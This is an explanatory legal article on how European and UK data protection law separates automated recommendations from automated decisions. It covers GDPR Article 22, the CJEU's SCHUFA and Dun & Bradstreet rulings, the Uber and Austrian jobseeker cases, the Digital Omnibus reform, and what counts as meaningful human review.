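# How law distinguishes automated recommendations from automated decisions and actions

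## What separates a recommendation, a decision and an action in law?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to determine how an organisation treats a person, for example whether a bank lends, an employer offers an interview or a public agency pays a benefit. The duties that legislators in Europe and the United States have imposed apply mostly to decisions. But much software only makes a recommendation, such as a score or a ranking, and a member of staff makes the choice. An organisation that uses software this way may therefore have far fewer legal duties to people than one whose software makes the decision, even if the same people are refused. Courts, regulators and scholars disagree about when a recommendation counts as a decision, and newer AI systems that choose a course of action and carry it out make the question harder.

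### From score to letter

An output is whatever a system produces, such as a score, a ranking, text or a command to another program. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding guide to the EU's AI Act, divide outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A prediction estimates an unknown value from known ones. A recommendation suggests a course of action to someone else. The guidelines' example is a recruitment system that proposes a candidate for people to evaluate. A decision, in the guidelines' sense, is a conclusion or choice by the system that produces an outcome without any human intervention. According to the guidelines, "If these recommendations are automatically applied, they become decisions."

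On this view, whether an output is a recommendation or a decision depends partly on what happens next. The word "refuse" on a screen can be a recommendation at one bank and a decision at another that runs identical software, because the banks have arranged for different things to follow. The label matters little for the guidelines' own purpose, because the AI Act's definition of an AI system lists all four kinds of output. It matters more when a law attaches duties to one kind but not another.

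Lawyers also use "decision" more widely, for the choice that settles how an organisation treats a person, whether a human or a machine makes it. In *Minding the machine*, a study of the EU's first rule on automated decisions, Lee Bygrave (2000) described a decision about a person as the adoption of an attitude, opinion or stance towards that person. It can take the form of a demand, or the granting or denial of a request. Plans, suggestions and advice may lead to a decision or prevent one, and Bygrave conceded that they can be hard to distinguish from decisions. In Bygrave's analysis, one difference is that a decision must bind its maker to some degree, so that the maker is likely to act on it, and an organisation cannot escape the rule merely by calling a process "advice".

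Bygrave considered website advertisements that adjust to a visitor's browsing history, and thought the better view was that software can make decisions, even if deciding is a mental act. He reasoned that the program's logical steps resemble human reasoning closely enough for the rule's purposes, and that in any case a person is responsible for the programming behind them.

An action is the step that puts a choice into effect, such as closing an account, making a payment or sending a refusal. A loan application shows how the parts fit together:

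1. A lender's model processes the application and produces a score, which falls below the lender's cut-off.
2. The system shows a loan officer a recommendation to refuse.
3. The officer, who handles 300 files a day, clicks to accept the recommendation.
4. The lender's system sends the refusal letter automatically.

The score and the recommendation are outputs, and the letter is an action. It is harder to say who or what made the decision. Formally, the officer made it by clicking. But an officer who handles 300 files in an eight-hour day without breaks has an average of 96 seconds for each, and the applicant could argue that the score had already determined the outcome. Someone else might attribute the decision to the manager, who set the cut-off months earlier and so chose, in general terms, whom the lender would turn away.

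A decision can also matter in law without any visible action. In Bygrave's example, job applicants take a psychological test and the employer then offers none of them a job. Their situation has not changed, but the decision may still affect them significantly.

An AI agent can join all these steps. The term has no settled meaning, but in January 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), used it for systems that combine a large language model, or a similar general-purpose model, with tools such as databases, memory and access to other software. The ICO expects agents to be able, to some extent, to perceive varied inputs, plan, act, and learn and remember. Its account excludes chatbots without external tools. In one of its examples, a shopping agent searches the web and offers a customer a list of options. Once the customer has picked one, the agent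 could pay and arrange delivery, so the customer still decides before the agent acts. The ICO also describes a possible future in which the agent anticipates a need and buys without a specific instruction.

### What depends on the label

The most serious consequence of automating a decision is that the law may prohibit it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no human had a real part. The law firm Bristows summarises it as a ban on such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or the law authorises it. A lender does not need any of these exceptions if its loan officer really makes the decision. The UK, which inherited the rule, has since limited the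 ban to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, though people can still challenge other automated decisions and get a human review.

Notice and the right to contest depend on the same distinction. As the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* explains, UK organisations must tell people about important automated decisions, and those people can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. But under the EU's earlier rule, as Bygrave reads it, a successful objection only obliged the organisation to review its criteria critically, and it could still keep them.

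A person's right to an explanation may also depend on whether the law treats an output as a recommendation or a decision. The European Union's Data Protection Directive (1995), the GDPR's predecessor, gave people a right to know the logic of automatic processing "at least" where it led to an automated decision. The controller, the body that determines why and how personal data are processed, owed them this explanation. The GDPR has a similar right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Rödl & Partner's *France*, a law firm's article on automated decisions, describes a dispute over its extent. A man contesting a refusal asked an Austrian company how it had evaluated him, and the company partly declined, citing trade secrets. The EU Court of Justice held that people can demand concise, transparent and accessible explanations. Someone turned down by an officer who followed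 a model's recommendation has a weaker claim to one, because the officer's involvement may take the refusal outside the decisions for which the law guarantees an explanation.

Liability depends on the distinction less directly. The 1995 Directive required the controller to compensate anyone who suffered damage from unlawful processing, unless it could prove that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage. An automated refusal that met none of the exceptions could be unlawful for that reason alone. If an officer had used the same score to make the same refusal, the applicant would have needed to show some other breach. The distinction could therefore determine whether the applicant had a claim, but the controller was the party to sue in either case.

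Some duties applied to both advice and decisions. The Directive required accurate data and fair processing for any score, however the lender used it. But an organisation can try to avoid the heavier duties by putting a person between the output and the decision letter, which takes little effort if 96 seconds of that person's time are enough.

### Five kinds of test

Legislators and courts have used five main kinds of test to fix the point at which duties begin.

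| Test | The duties apply when |
|---|---|
| No human involved | no person had a real part in the decision |
| Determining role | the output in practice settles what someone else then does |
| Material influence | the output affects the result, even though a person decides |
| Replacement of human judgment | the organisation uses the output in place of a person's own assessment |
| Listed harm | the person suffered a harm that the law names, such as a refusal of credit, whoever or whatever decided |

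These tests call for different evidence. A regulator checking whether a human had a real part in a refusal has to learn what the officer did with the file. Proof that the score played a determining role is more likely to come from the lender's records as a whole, which would show how often officers depart from the score. A test based on harm may need little more than the refusal letter the applicant already has.

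These tests also have different weaknesses. A law that applies only where no human took part is the easiest to avoid, since adding a token reviewer may be enough to escape it. A material influence test covers far more advice, but it burdens organisations that use software as one modest aid among several. A harm test removes the need to establish who decided, but it protects people only against the harms that legislators thought to list.

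### Where the no-human test came from

Bygrave traces the first test in the table to France's data protection law of January 1978. The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), contains two versions of the rule. Both apply to decisions that involve judging human conduct and limit the use of automated processing that produces a profile of someone's personality. Courts could not base such a decision on that processing, and public authorities and private bodies could not make it their *sole* basis.

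The word "sole" separates the rule for authorities and private bodies from the stricter rule for courts. A French judge could not base a ruling even partly on a computer profile, whereas a French bank could rely heavily on one if something else also entered into the decision. The same law gave people a right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results invoked against them, whether or not those results were the sole basis for a decision, so it already regulated some uses of automated advice. The more lenient rule, for authorities and private bodies, was the one that spread.

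Bygrave counted fewer than a handful of countries with comparable provisions before the EU adopted its Directive in 1995, among them Portugal and Spain. Article 15 of the Directive required every member state to give people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected the person, and that rested solely on automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, reliability or creditworthiness. The article allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, generally with safeguards such as a chance for the person to put a point of view. National legislators had some freedom in how they implemented the right. Belgium prohibited such decisions, whereas Norway, outside the EU, left each person to object.

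Bygrave quotes the European Commission on two worries behind the article. When it proposed the Directive in 1990, the Commission feared that powerful institutions would judge people on their "data shadow" alone, leaving them no influence over decisions that mattered to them. Bygrave connects this fear with human dignity, because being judged by a machine may be an insult even if the judgment is correct. In 1992, the Commission also worried about the people who use the machine. It wrote that the machine's results have "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker might give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

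The wording of Article 15 addresses the first worry better than the second. Read literally, the rule would not cover an official who defers to a computer, as the Commission had described, because the official's presence means that the decision is no longer solely automated. The Commission's 1992 commentary suggests a broader aim. The Commission accepted data processing as an aid but insisted that human judgment "must have its place", and it objected to employers rejecting or even ranking applicants solely on the basis of a computerised personality test. It also said that a bank could approve loans on a score alone, but that if the score was negative, the bank had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

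Bygrave proposed reading "solely" in a relative sense. Read strictly, the word would leave the article with nothing to cover, because people write every program and no decision is wholly automatic. Bygrave thought it should cover decisions where no person has any real influence on the outcome, including those where a named official formally adopts a result that nobody has actively assessed. This reading brings officials who defer to the program back within the rule, but it also makes the law depend on what the official thought, or at least did, before adopting the result.

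Even so, Bygrave doubted that Article 15 would achieve much. Someone who invoked it had to show a decision, a significant effect, solely automated processing and an evaluation of personal aspects. The claim failed if any one of these was missing, and Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards. The last condition, for instance, excluded a cash machine's refusal of a withdrawal because the account was empty, but covered a refusal based on an automated analysis of the customer's payment history.

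The GDPR replaced the Directive and carried the rule over into Article 22. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* compares the two provisions and finds the newer one more protective on its face. The older uncertainties remained. De Cooman, writing in French about the Court of Justice's first major judgment on Article 22, lists four controversies among legal scholars, including what counts as the decision when profiling passes through several stages and whether human control must be effective or can be merely nominal.

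## When does a score count as a decision under the GDPR?

Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, began to apply in May 2018, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted it in December 2023, in a dispute over a German credit score. Lawyers usually call the case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, after the credit agency involved. It deals with where the decision is made when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it, which is one of the controversies on De Cooman's list.

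### Conditions, exceptions and safeguards

The CJEU found that Article 22 applies only when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Bygrave included a fourth condition, an evaluation of personal aspects. Article 22 mentions profiling only as one kind of automated processing, so on its wording even a cash machine's refusal to pay out from an empty account could count, if the effect on the customer were serious enough. Omitting the fourth condition may make less difference than it appears to, because recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, still describes these decisions as ones that evaluate personal aspects.

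A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the examples of cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit. Similarly significant effects are harder to define, but recital 71 mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. According to Rijo, most advertising does not have effects this significant, so the website advertisements that Bygrave discussed would usually be excluded.

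The three exceptions, for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent, come with safeguards. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must set its own safeguards. The CJEU held that these must include the same rights, appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, the controller also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

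Under the safeguards, the person affected can request human review after the decision. A lender's offer of such a review does not show that a human made the original decision.

Article 22 is worded as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but the CJEU treated it as a prohibition in principle, so controllers must comply even if nobody invokes it. Controllers that make automated decisions must also tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

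### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that informs banks and other businesses about people's creditworthiness. Its score is the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. To calculate it, SCHUFA assigns the person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as that group has.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms. The score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA would not disclose the factors in the calculation or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information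 and that the businesses receiving it made the decisions.

The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court doubted SCHUFA's account of its own role and asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. If so, SCHUFA had to give OQ meaningful information about the logic of the score. Otherwise OQ could only have asked the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

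### How the score became the decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly in the SCHUFA case. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure". The court concluded that the concept includes the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability. It did not require a decision to bind its maker to some degree, although Bygrave had thought this necessary. SCHUFA's score would have fitted that requirement poorly, because SCHUFA itself neither lent nor refused to lend.

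The judges took a single paragraph to deal with the requirement that processing be solely automated. All sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described it as automated. This had large consequences because the judges asked whether software alone had produced the score, whereas a bank would have wanted them to ask that about the loan refusal.

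The Wiesbaden court found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that such a score affects the applicant at least significantly. It held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

Genicot finds it curious that the judges used the lenders' reliance on the score to establish its effect, since that reliance looks like a reason to call the score a decision. The result is the same either way, but it depends heavily on the finding that lenders relied on the score. If they had often ignored low scores, the score would have had no significant effect, and the broad reading of "decision" would not have helped OQ.

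The judges then checked their reading against the purpose of the rule. SCHUFA had argued that scoring was only a preparatory act. If that were right, the agency would have taken no automated decision, so an applicant could not demand an explanation from it. The applicant could not get one from the lender either, even if the lender's refusal was itself an automated decision, because lenders generally do not have the information. The CJEU thought this would create "a lacuna in legal protection" and a risk that businesses would circumvent Article 22.

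The scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. In Germany the most likely basis for an exception was a provision of the federal data protection act, which allowed businesses to use credit scores if, among other conditions, the score rested on a scientifically recognised statistical method and not on address data alone. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the provision because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left the national court to assess the provision, but held that national legislators may not authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles, and may not fix in advance how to balance a company's interests against those of the person it scores.

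### What is left for the bank's employee to decide

Noguera writes in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse OQ a loan, though the judgment's summary of the facts mentions only that a third party refused it. Before the ruling, according to Noguera, companies understood that having a human at the last step kept them outside Article 22, even if that person relied heavily on a score. Such a person no longer protects the agency that produced the score, because the score itself now counts as the decision.

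Bygrave's loose reading of "solely" was meant to cover decisions in which an official defers to the automated output, but applying it requires evidence of what the official thought or did. The SCHUFA test covers many of the same cases without that evidence.

The behaviour of the bank's staff still matters because it shows whether the score plays a determining role. Suppose that 1,000 applicants fall below a bank's cut-off in a year. If the staff refuse 990 of them, a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. If they refuse 700, the score's role is much less clear, and the CJEU gave no figure. Even a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, because staff who had never seen it might have refused most of the same people after looking at the same debts and missed payments. To dispute that it relies on the score, a bank could have staff assess a sample of files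 without it and compare the results.

This evidence concerns the bank's general practice, so careful work on one file may not change whether the score counts as an automated decision. If an employee studied OQ's finances for an hour and then refused the loan, the agency might still have taken an automated decision about OQ, because banks almost always follow low scores, even though the bank's refusal counted as human. If the employee merely clicked to refuse the loan, both the score and the refusal could fall under Article 22. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle how much an employee has to do before a refusal counts as human.

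### A test that depends on the customer

Some regulators and commentators thought the ruling would reach far beyond credit agencies. The Hamburg data protection authority, for example, suggested that it applied to AI-based decision systems more generally. Boardman and Lölfing, two lawyers at Bird & Bird, call this an overstatement in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. They read the ruling as covering only scores that carry heavy weight and can significantly affect people. They also question the ruling's premise because, in their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider other factors and not decide solely on the score.

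Such a clause is weak evidence of what lenders do, and the Wiesbaden finding was about practice. The test also does not require lenders to rely solely on the score. Genicot describes how many lenders consider several factors but automatically refuse anyone whose score is below a threshold. The other factors make no difference for those applicants. Boardman and Lölfing are more convincing about the ruling's reach. The CJEU relied on the referring court's account of lending practice, so another court with evidence about another kind of score could find that the score does not determine the outcome.

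The more serious difficulty is timing. Under the CJEU's reasoning, the same score can be a decision when one bank buys it and only information when another does. But an agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how its customers will use the score. Genicot credits this point to Binns and Veale, who have written on multi-stage profiling. Agencies also supply scores for decisions on tenancies, jobs and insurance, where the score may carry more or less weight than in lending.

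Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, whatever the buyer does with it, and cites a US law that requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. This would solve the timing problem. But Article 22 is a prohibition, not a duty to disclose like the US rule, so an agency in the EU would need an exception even for a score that no lender heeded and that had no significant effect on anyone. As a more modest remedy, agencies could require their customers to report how often a low score ends in refusal, and could then inform people accordingly.

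A lender may also combine several scores, such as a credit score bought from one agency, a fraud score bought from another, and an income estimate from its own model. If a poor result on either purchased score triggers a refusal, each plays a determining role, and both agencies have taken decisions. If the lender's software instead adds the three results together, a high income can make up for a poor credit score, so neither agency's score settles the outcome. Software still produces the whole outcome, but the determining score is the lender's total, and the applicant would have to pursue the lender.

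### When the lender calculates its own score

The CJEU said the gap in protection arises where "three stakeholders are involved". The loan example in the first section has only two, the applicant and the lender. The lender's own model produces the score, and the officer clicks to accept it.

Much of the SCHUFA reasoning applies to this case. Software alone calculated the creditworthiness score. If the lender's officers refuse nearly everyone below the cut-off, the score plays a determining role, regardless of what this officer did in the 96 seconds available. The wording of Article 22 does not make the score's status as a decision depend on who owns the model.

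There are also good arguments against extending the ruling to a lender that runs its own model. The ruling, as Noguera quotes it, concerns a score that a credit information agency calculates and transmits to a third party. A lender that runs its own model has the information that an applicant would want, and Boardman and Lölfing see room to distinguish situations in which no gap in protection would arise. A court can also hold this lender responsible without treating the score as the decision, by examining the refusal and asking whether the loan officer really took part.

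The case for extending the test to in-house scores seems stronger, because excluding them would leave a similar gap. The lender can explain its own score, but it may not have to if the officer's click takes the refusal outside Article 22. The narrower reading would also give a lender lighter duties if it built a model than if it bought the same score from an agency. That is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose, which the CJEU says is to protect people against the particular risks of automated processing.

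Until a court settles the point, the applicant can argue either that the score was itself the decision, or that the officer had no real part in the refusal, so it was solely automated. The first argument needs figures on how often the lender's officers depart from the score's recommendations. The second needs evidence of how this officer, or officers in general, handle files. If the officers lend to a third of the people below the cut-off after looking into their finances, both arguments probably fail and the score is only a recommendation.

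If either argument succeeds, the lender has not necessarily broken the law. It can try to show that the decision was necessary for the loan contract, or that the applicant explicitly consented. Boardman and Lölfing doubt that consent is a sound basis for credit decisions, because applicants would probably suffer for withholding it and so would not be choosing freely. Even if one of these exceptions applies, the lender must let the applicant express their view, contest the refusal and have a person intervene.

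### What the applicant can find out

The SCHUFA judgment established that the agency could owe OQ an explanation, but left open what the explanation had to contain. The Court of Justice answered this in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which arose from the Austrian refusal described in the first section. According to Rijo's summary of the ruling, controllers must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must put that claim to the competent authority or court, rather than simply refusing to answer. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that complied with it.

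SCHUFA's reply to OQ would probably fail this test. SCHUFA described its method in general terms and withheld the rest, citing trade secrecy, so OQ could not tell how it had arrived at 85.96% or whether the entries she disputed had lowered the score. A description of the procedure SCHUFA had applied to her data could have helped her contest the result.

To be sure of an explanation, the applicant in the loan example must first establish that there was an automated decision. For an in-house score, that may depend on the lender's refusal rates, which only the lender knows. According to Rijo, most people discover that a controller has taken an automated decision about them by requesting access to their personal data. But a lender that sincerely regards its scores as recommendations may answer that it has taken no automated decision. The applicant would then have to complain to a data protection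 authority, or sue, to get the evidence.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The Commission wanted to replace Article 22's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed when specific conditions are met. It also wanted to make clear that, under the exception for contracts, an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

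A ban on automated decisions with three exceptions may allow exactly the same decisions as a permission with three conditions. The choice between them would matter in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. Replacing the ban with a permission would also have weakened the CJEU's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition in principle.

The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The first compromise text to circulate in the Council appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April 2026 the Council's presidency restored a milder amendment to Article 22. According to the presidency's explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026),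 the text keeps the right, the prohibition and all three exceptions as they are in the GDPR. The clarification about contracts appears only in recital 38, which guides the interpretation of the article but does not change its wording.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the presidency's next text on the GDPR in May, includes the same clarification. Under its version of recital 38, the fact that a human could also take the decision does not prevent the controller from automating it. The wording under discussion also included a request that controllers use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

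For the lender in the loan example, this clarification would matter more than the form of Article 22. At present, an applicant can argue that automation was not necessary because a loan officer could have assessed the file. The recital would remove that argument. The lender would still have to show that it needed the decision to enter into the contract, and give the applicant the safeguards. But it would have less reason to employ an officer merely to confirm the system's result. It could openly automate the refusal and offer human review to applicants who asked for it.

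A credit agency would gain less, since it has no contract with the people it scores. However, the exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", which could mean the lender, and Boardman and Lölfing think an agency could argue this. In any case, the recital concerns when an automated decision is lawful and does not change the meaning of "decision", so the SCHUFA test would still apply.

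The Council took longer than planned to agree its negotiating mandate. In June 2026, after presenting five compromise texts in as many months, the presidency asked the member states' ambassadors to approve a mandate (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The item was removed from the agenda when a group of states led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, by the industry association AAVIT. The ambassadors considered a new compromise on 7 October without adopting it. On 21 October they agreed a 179-page mandate, which the Council circulated as document 14756/26 (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

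White's press report on the mandate, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but mentions no change to automated decisions. The spring drafts are therefore better evidence of where the governments were heading on Article 22 than of the exact words they agreed in October.

The Parliament has not yet adopted a position and cannot negotiate with the Council until it does. Rudl expects this in February 2027. A joint draft report by the Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The joint draft does not bind the Parliament, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the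 proposal. Article 22 applies in its current form until the two institutions agree on a final text and that text takes effect.

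## How much human involvement is enough, and do reviewers really review?

The SCHUFA judgment left open how much a human reviewer must do. European regulators had given a partial answer before the GDPR began to apply, and courts in Amsterdam and Vienna have since considered the work of reviewers at a ride-hailing company and an employment service. The legal tests depend on whether reviewers can correct a system's mistakes, and studies of how often they do so have had mixed results.

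### The criteria in the European guidelines

The EU's data protection authorities interpreted Article 22 in guidelines known as WP251, adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board, in which the same authorities now sit, later endorsed the guidelines. They do not bind courts, but regulators still use them as a starting point. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) repeats their warning that a controller "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement".

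In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's regulator, the AEPD, quotes the criteria for human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In an example from WP251, an automated process in effect produces a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before making the final decision. That decision is not solely automated, but it would be if staff routinely applied automatically generated profiles and had no actual influence on the result.

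A lender can prove a reviewer's authority with a job description and support a claim of competence with training records. Proving that the reviewer considered the relevant data is harder, because that happens file by file and may leave no trace. WP251 asks controllers to record the degree of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks of a planned use of data. But the assessment describes what the controller intends reviewers to do, so it is poor evidence of what a reviewer did with a particular application.

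The Dutch authority observed that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful, and published its own guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* says the authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm does not use, so a second look at the same data is not enough. For example, an officer who sees only the debts and payment history that went into the score can spot an obvious error in them, but cannot learn that the applicant started a better-paid job last week.

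### Uber and Ola

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined reviewers' work in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how the companies used their data, and some of the information they could demand depended on whether the companies had made automated decisions about them.

According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber notified some of the drivers that it had found fraud and closed their accounts. They lost significant income, and nobody at the company had any personal contact with them. Uber argued that people had made these decisions. It said that members of a specialist risk team examined the signals its software had raised, and that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account.

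A district court had accepted this in March 2021, but the Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and it had not given the drivers a chance to respond before it acted. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's note, treats the ruling as a guide to what genuine human involvement should include.

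The ruling fits the WP251 criteria closely. Uber's reviewers seem to have had authority, since they could decline to close an account. But Uber failed to show that they were competent, and they could hardly have had all the relevant data without the drivers' side of the story. The ruling also shows that the company bears the risk when its records are thin. The drivers could not know what happened inside the risk team, so the court expected Uber to explain it. Adding a second reviewer did not help Uber's case, because it could say little about what either reviewer had done.

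Other parts of the litigation concerned outputs that nobody reviewed individually. According to WageIndicator, the drivers asked Ola about its fraud probability scores, its profiles of drivers' earnings and its allocation of journeys. They asked Uber how it matched drivers with passengers, set prices and averaged ratings. Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Dutch appeal court treated several of these processes as automated decisions, including the assignment of rides and the fraud scores.

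Uber did not comply fully. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The Court of Appeal had also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

### The Austrian jobseeker score

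Austria's public employment service planned a system with more elaborate human review than Uber's. From 2016 it developed a statistical model, AMAS, that estimated a jobseeker's chance of working for a certain number of days within a set period. The model used data such as age group, gender, education, health impairments and care responsibilities. It grouped jobseekers by whether their estimated prospects were high, medium or low.

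The groups affected the help people could get. The service planned to concentrate support on people with medium prospects. Those with low prospects would have had access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. An adviser would interview each jobseeker, discuss the result and make the final classification. The model did not account for motivation, addiction, debts or housing, so advisers could add relevant information.

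In August 2020, the data protection authority banned the system before the service could make it compulsory for its advisers. The ban was to take effect in January 2021 unless the service found a suitable legal basis. The authority conceded that advisers made the final decision under internal rules, but feared that shorter consultations would lead them to adopt the computed value routinely. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It reasoned that people made the decision under the rules, and that whether staff followed those rules was separate from whether the processing was lawful.

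Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, then annulled the lower court's ruling in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The judges held that an adviser's final say did not prevent the score from being an automated decision, because in SCHUFA too the lender had decided whether to make the loan. They accepted that training and instructions might show that the classification did not rest exclusively on the model, but the model could still have determined it. The judges could not settle the matter themselves because the lower court had not established what other factors advisers considered and how much weight those carried.

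On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service, this time after examining how the advisers were supposed to work. Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first, and they could, and sometimes had to, depart from the computed value. The software could not overwrite their corrections. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible. Managers could track how often advisers changed the result and step in if an adviser accepted it routinely. PPC Land quotes the court's conclusion that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

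The data protection authority could now challenge the ruling only through an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The employment service had won, but it had already deleted the system and its data in the autumn of 2020. Its head put the loss at around €2.5 million and ruled out reviving the system, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

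The 2025 ruling is useful to organisations because it describes a set of controls that satisfied a court. It is weaker evidence of how advisers would behave. The court found no indication that they would let the score decide despite their instructions, but the service had run only a pilot before the ban, so nobody could measure what advisers across the country would have done over years of short appointments with the computed group already on the screen.

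### The UK puts "meaningful" into statute

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) added this definition when it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

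Article 22B prohibits solely automated decisions in two situations. The first, which has exceptions, is when the decision involves sensitive data. The second is when the organisation processes the data under "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes Parliament has approved in advance. For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

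A British lender using ordinary financial data therefore has less to gain from a token reviewer than an EU lender does, because it may openly automate the refusal. But if the officer's click counts as meaningful involvement, the lender still avoids having to provide the Article 22C safeguards.

Article 22D lets a government minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that declare human involvement in particular cases to be meaningful or not. New regulations could therefore change whether a category of refusals counts as having meaningful human involvement, even if reviewers work exactly as before.

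The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. Under that definition, a loan refusal would not be entirely automated if the loan officer had an accept button, even if the officer never looked at the file.

The regulator explains the general test in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published in March 2026. It expects the person involved to:

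- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The draft applies these criteria to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Someone who only designed the system or entered the data does not count as a reviewer. The ICO gives an example of meaningful involvement in which a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning.

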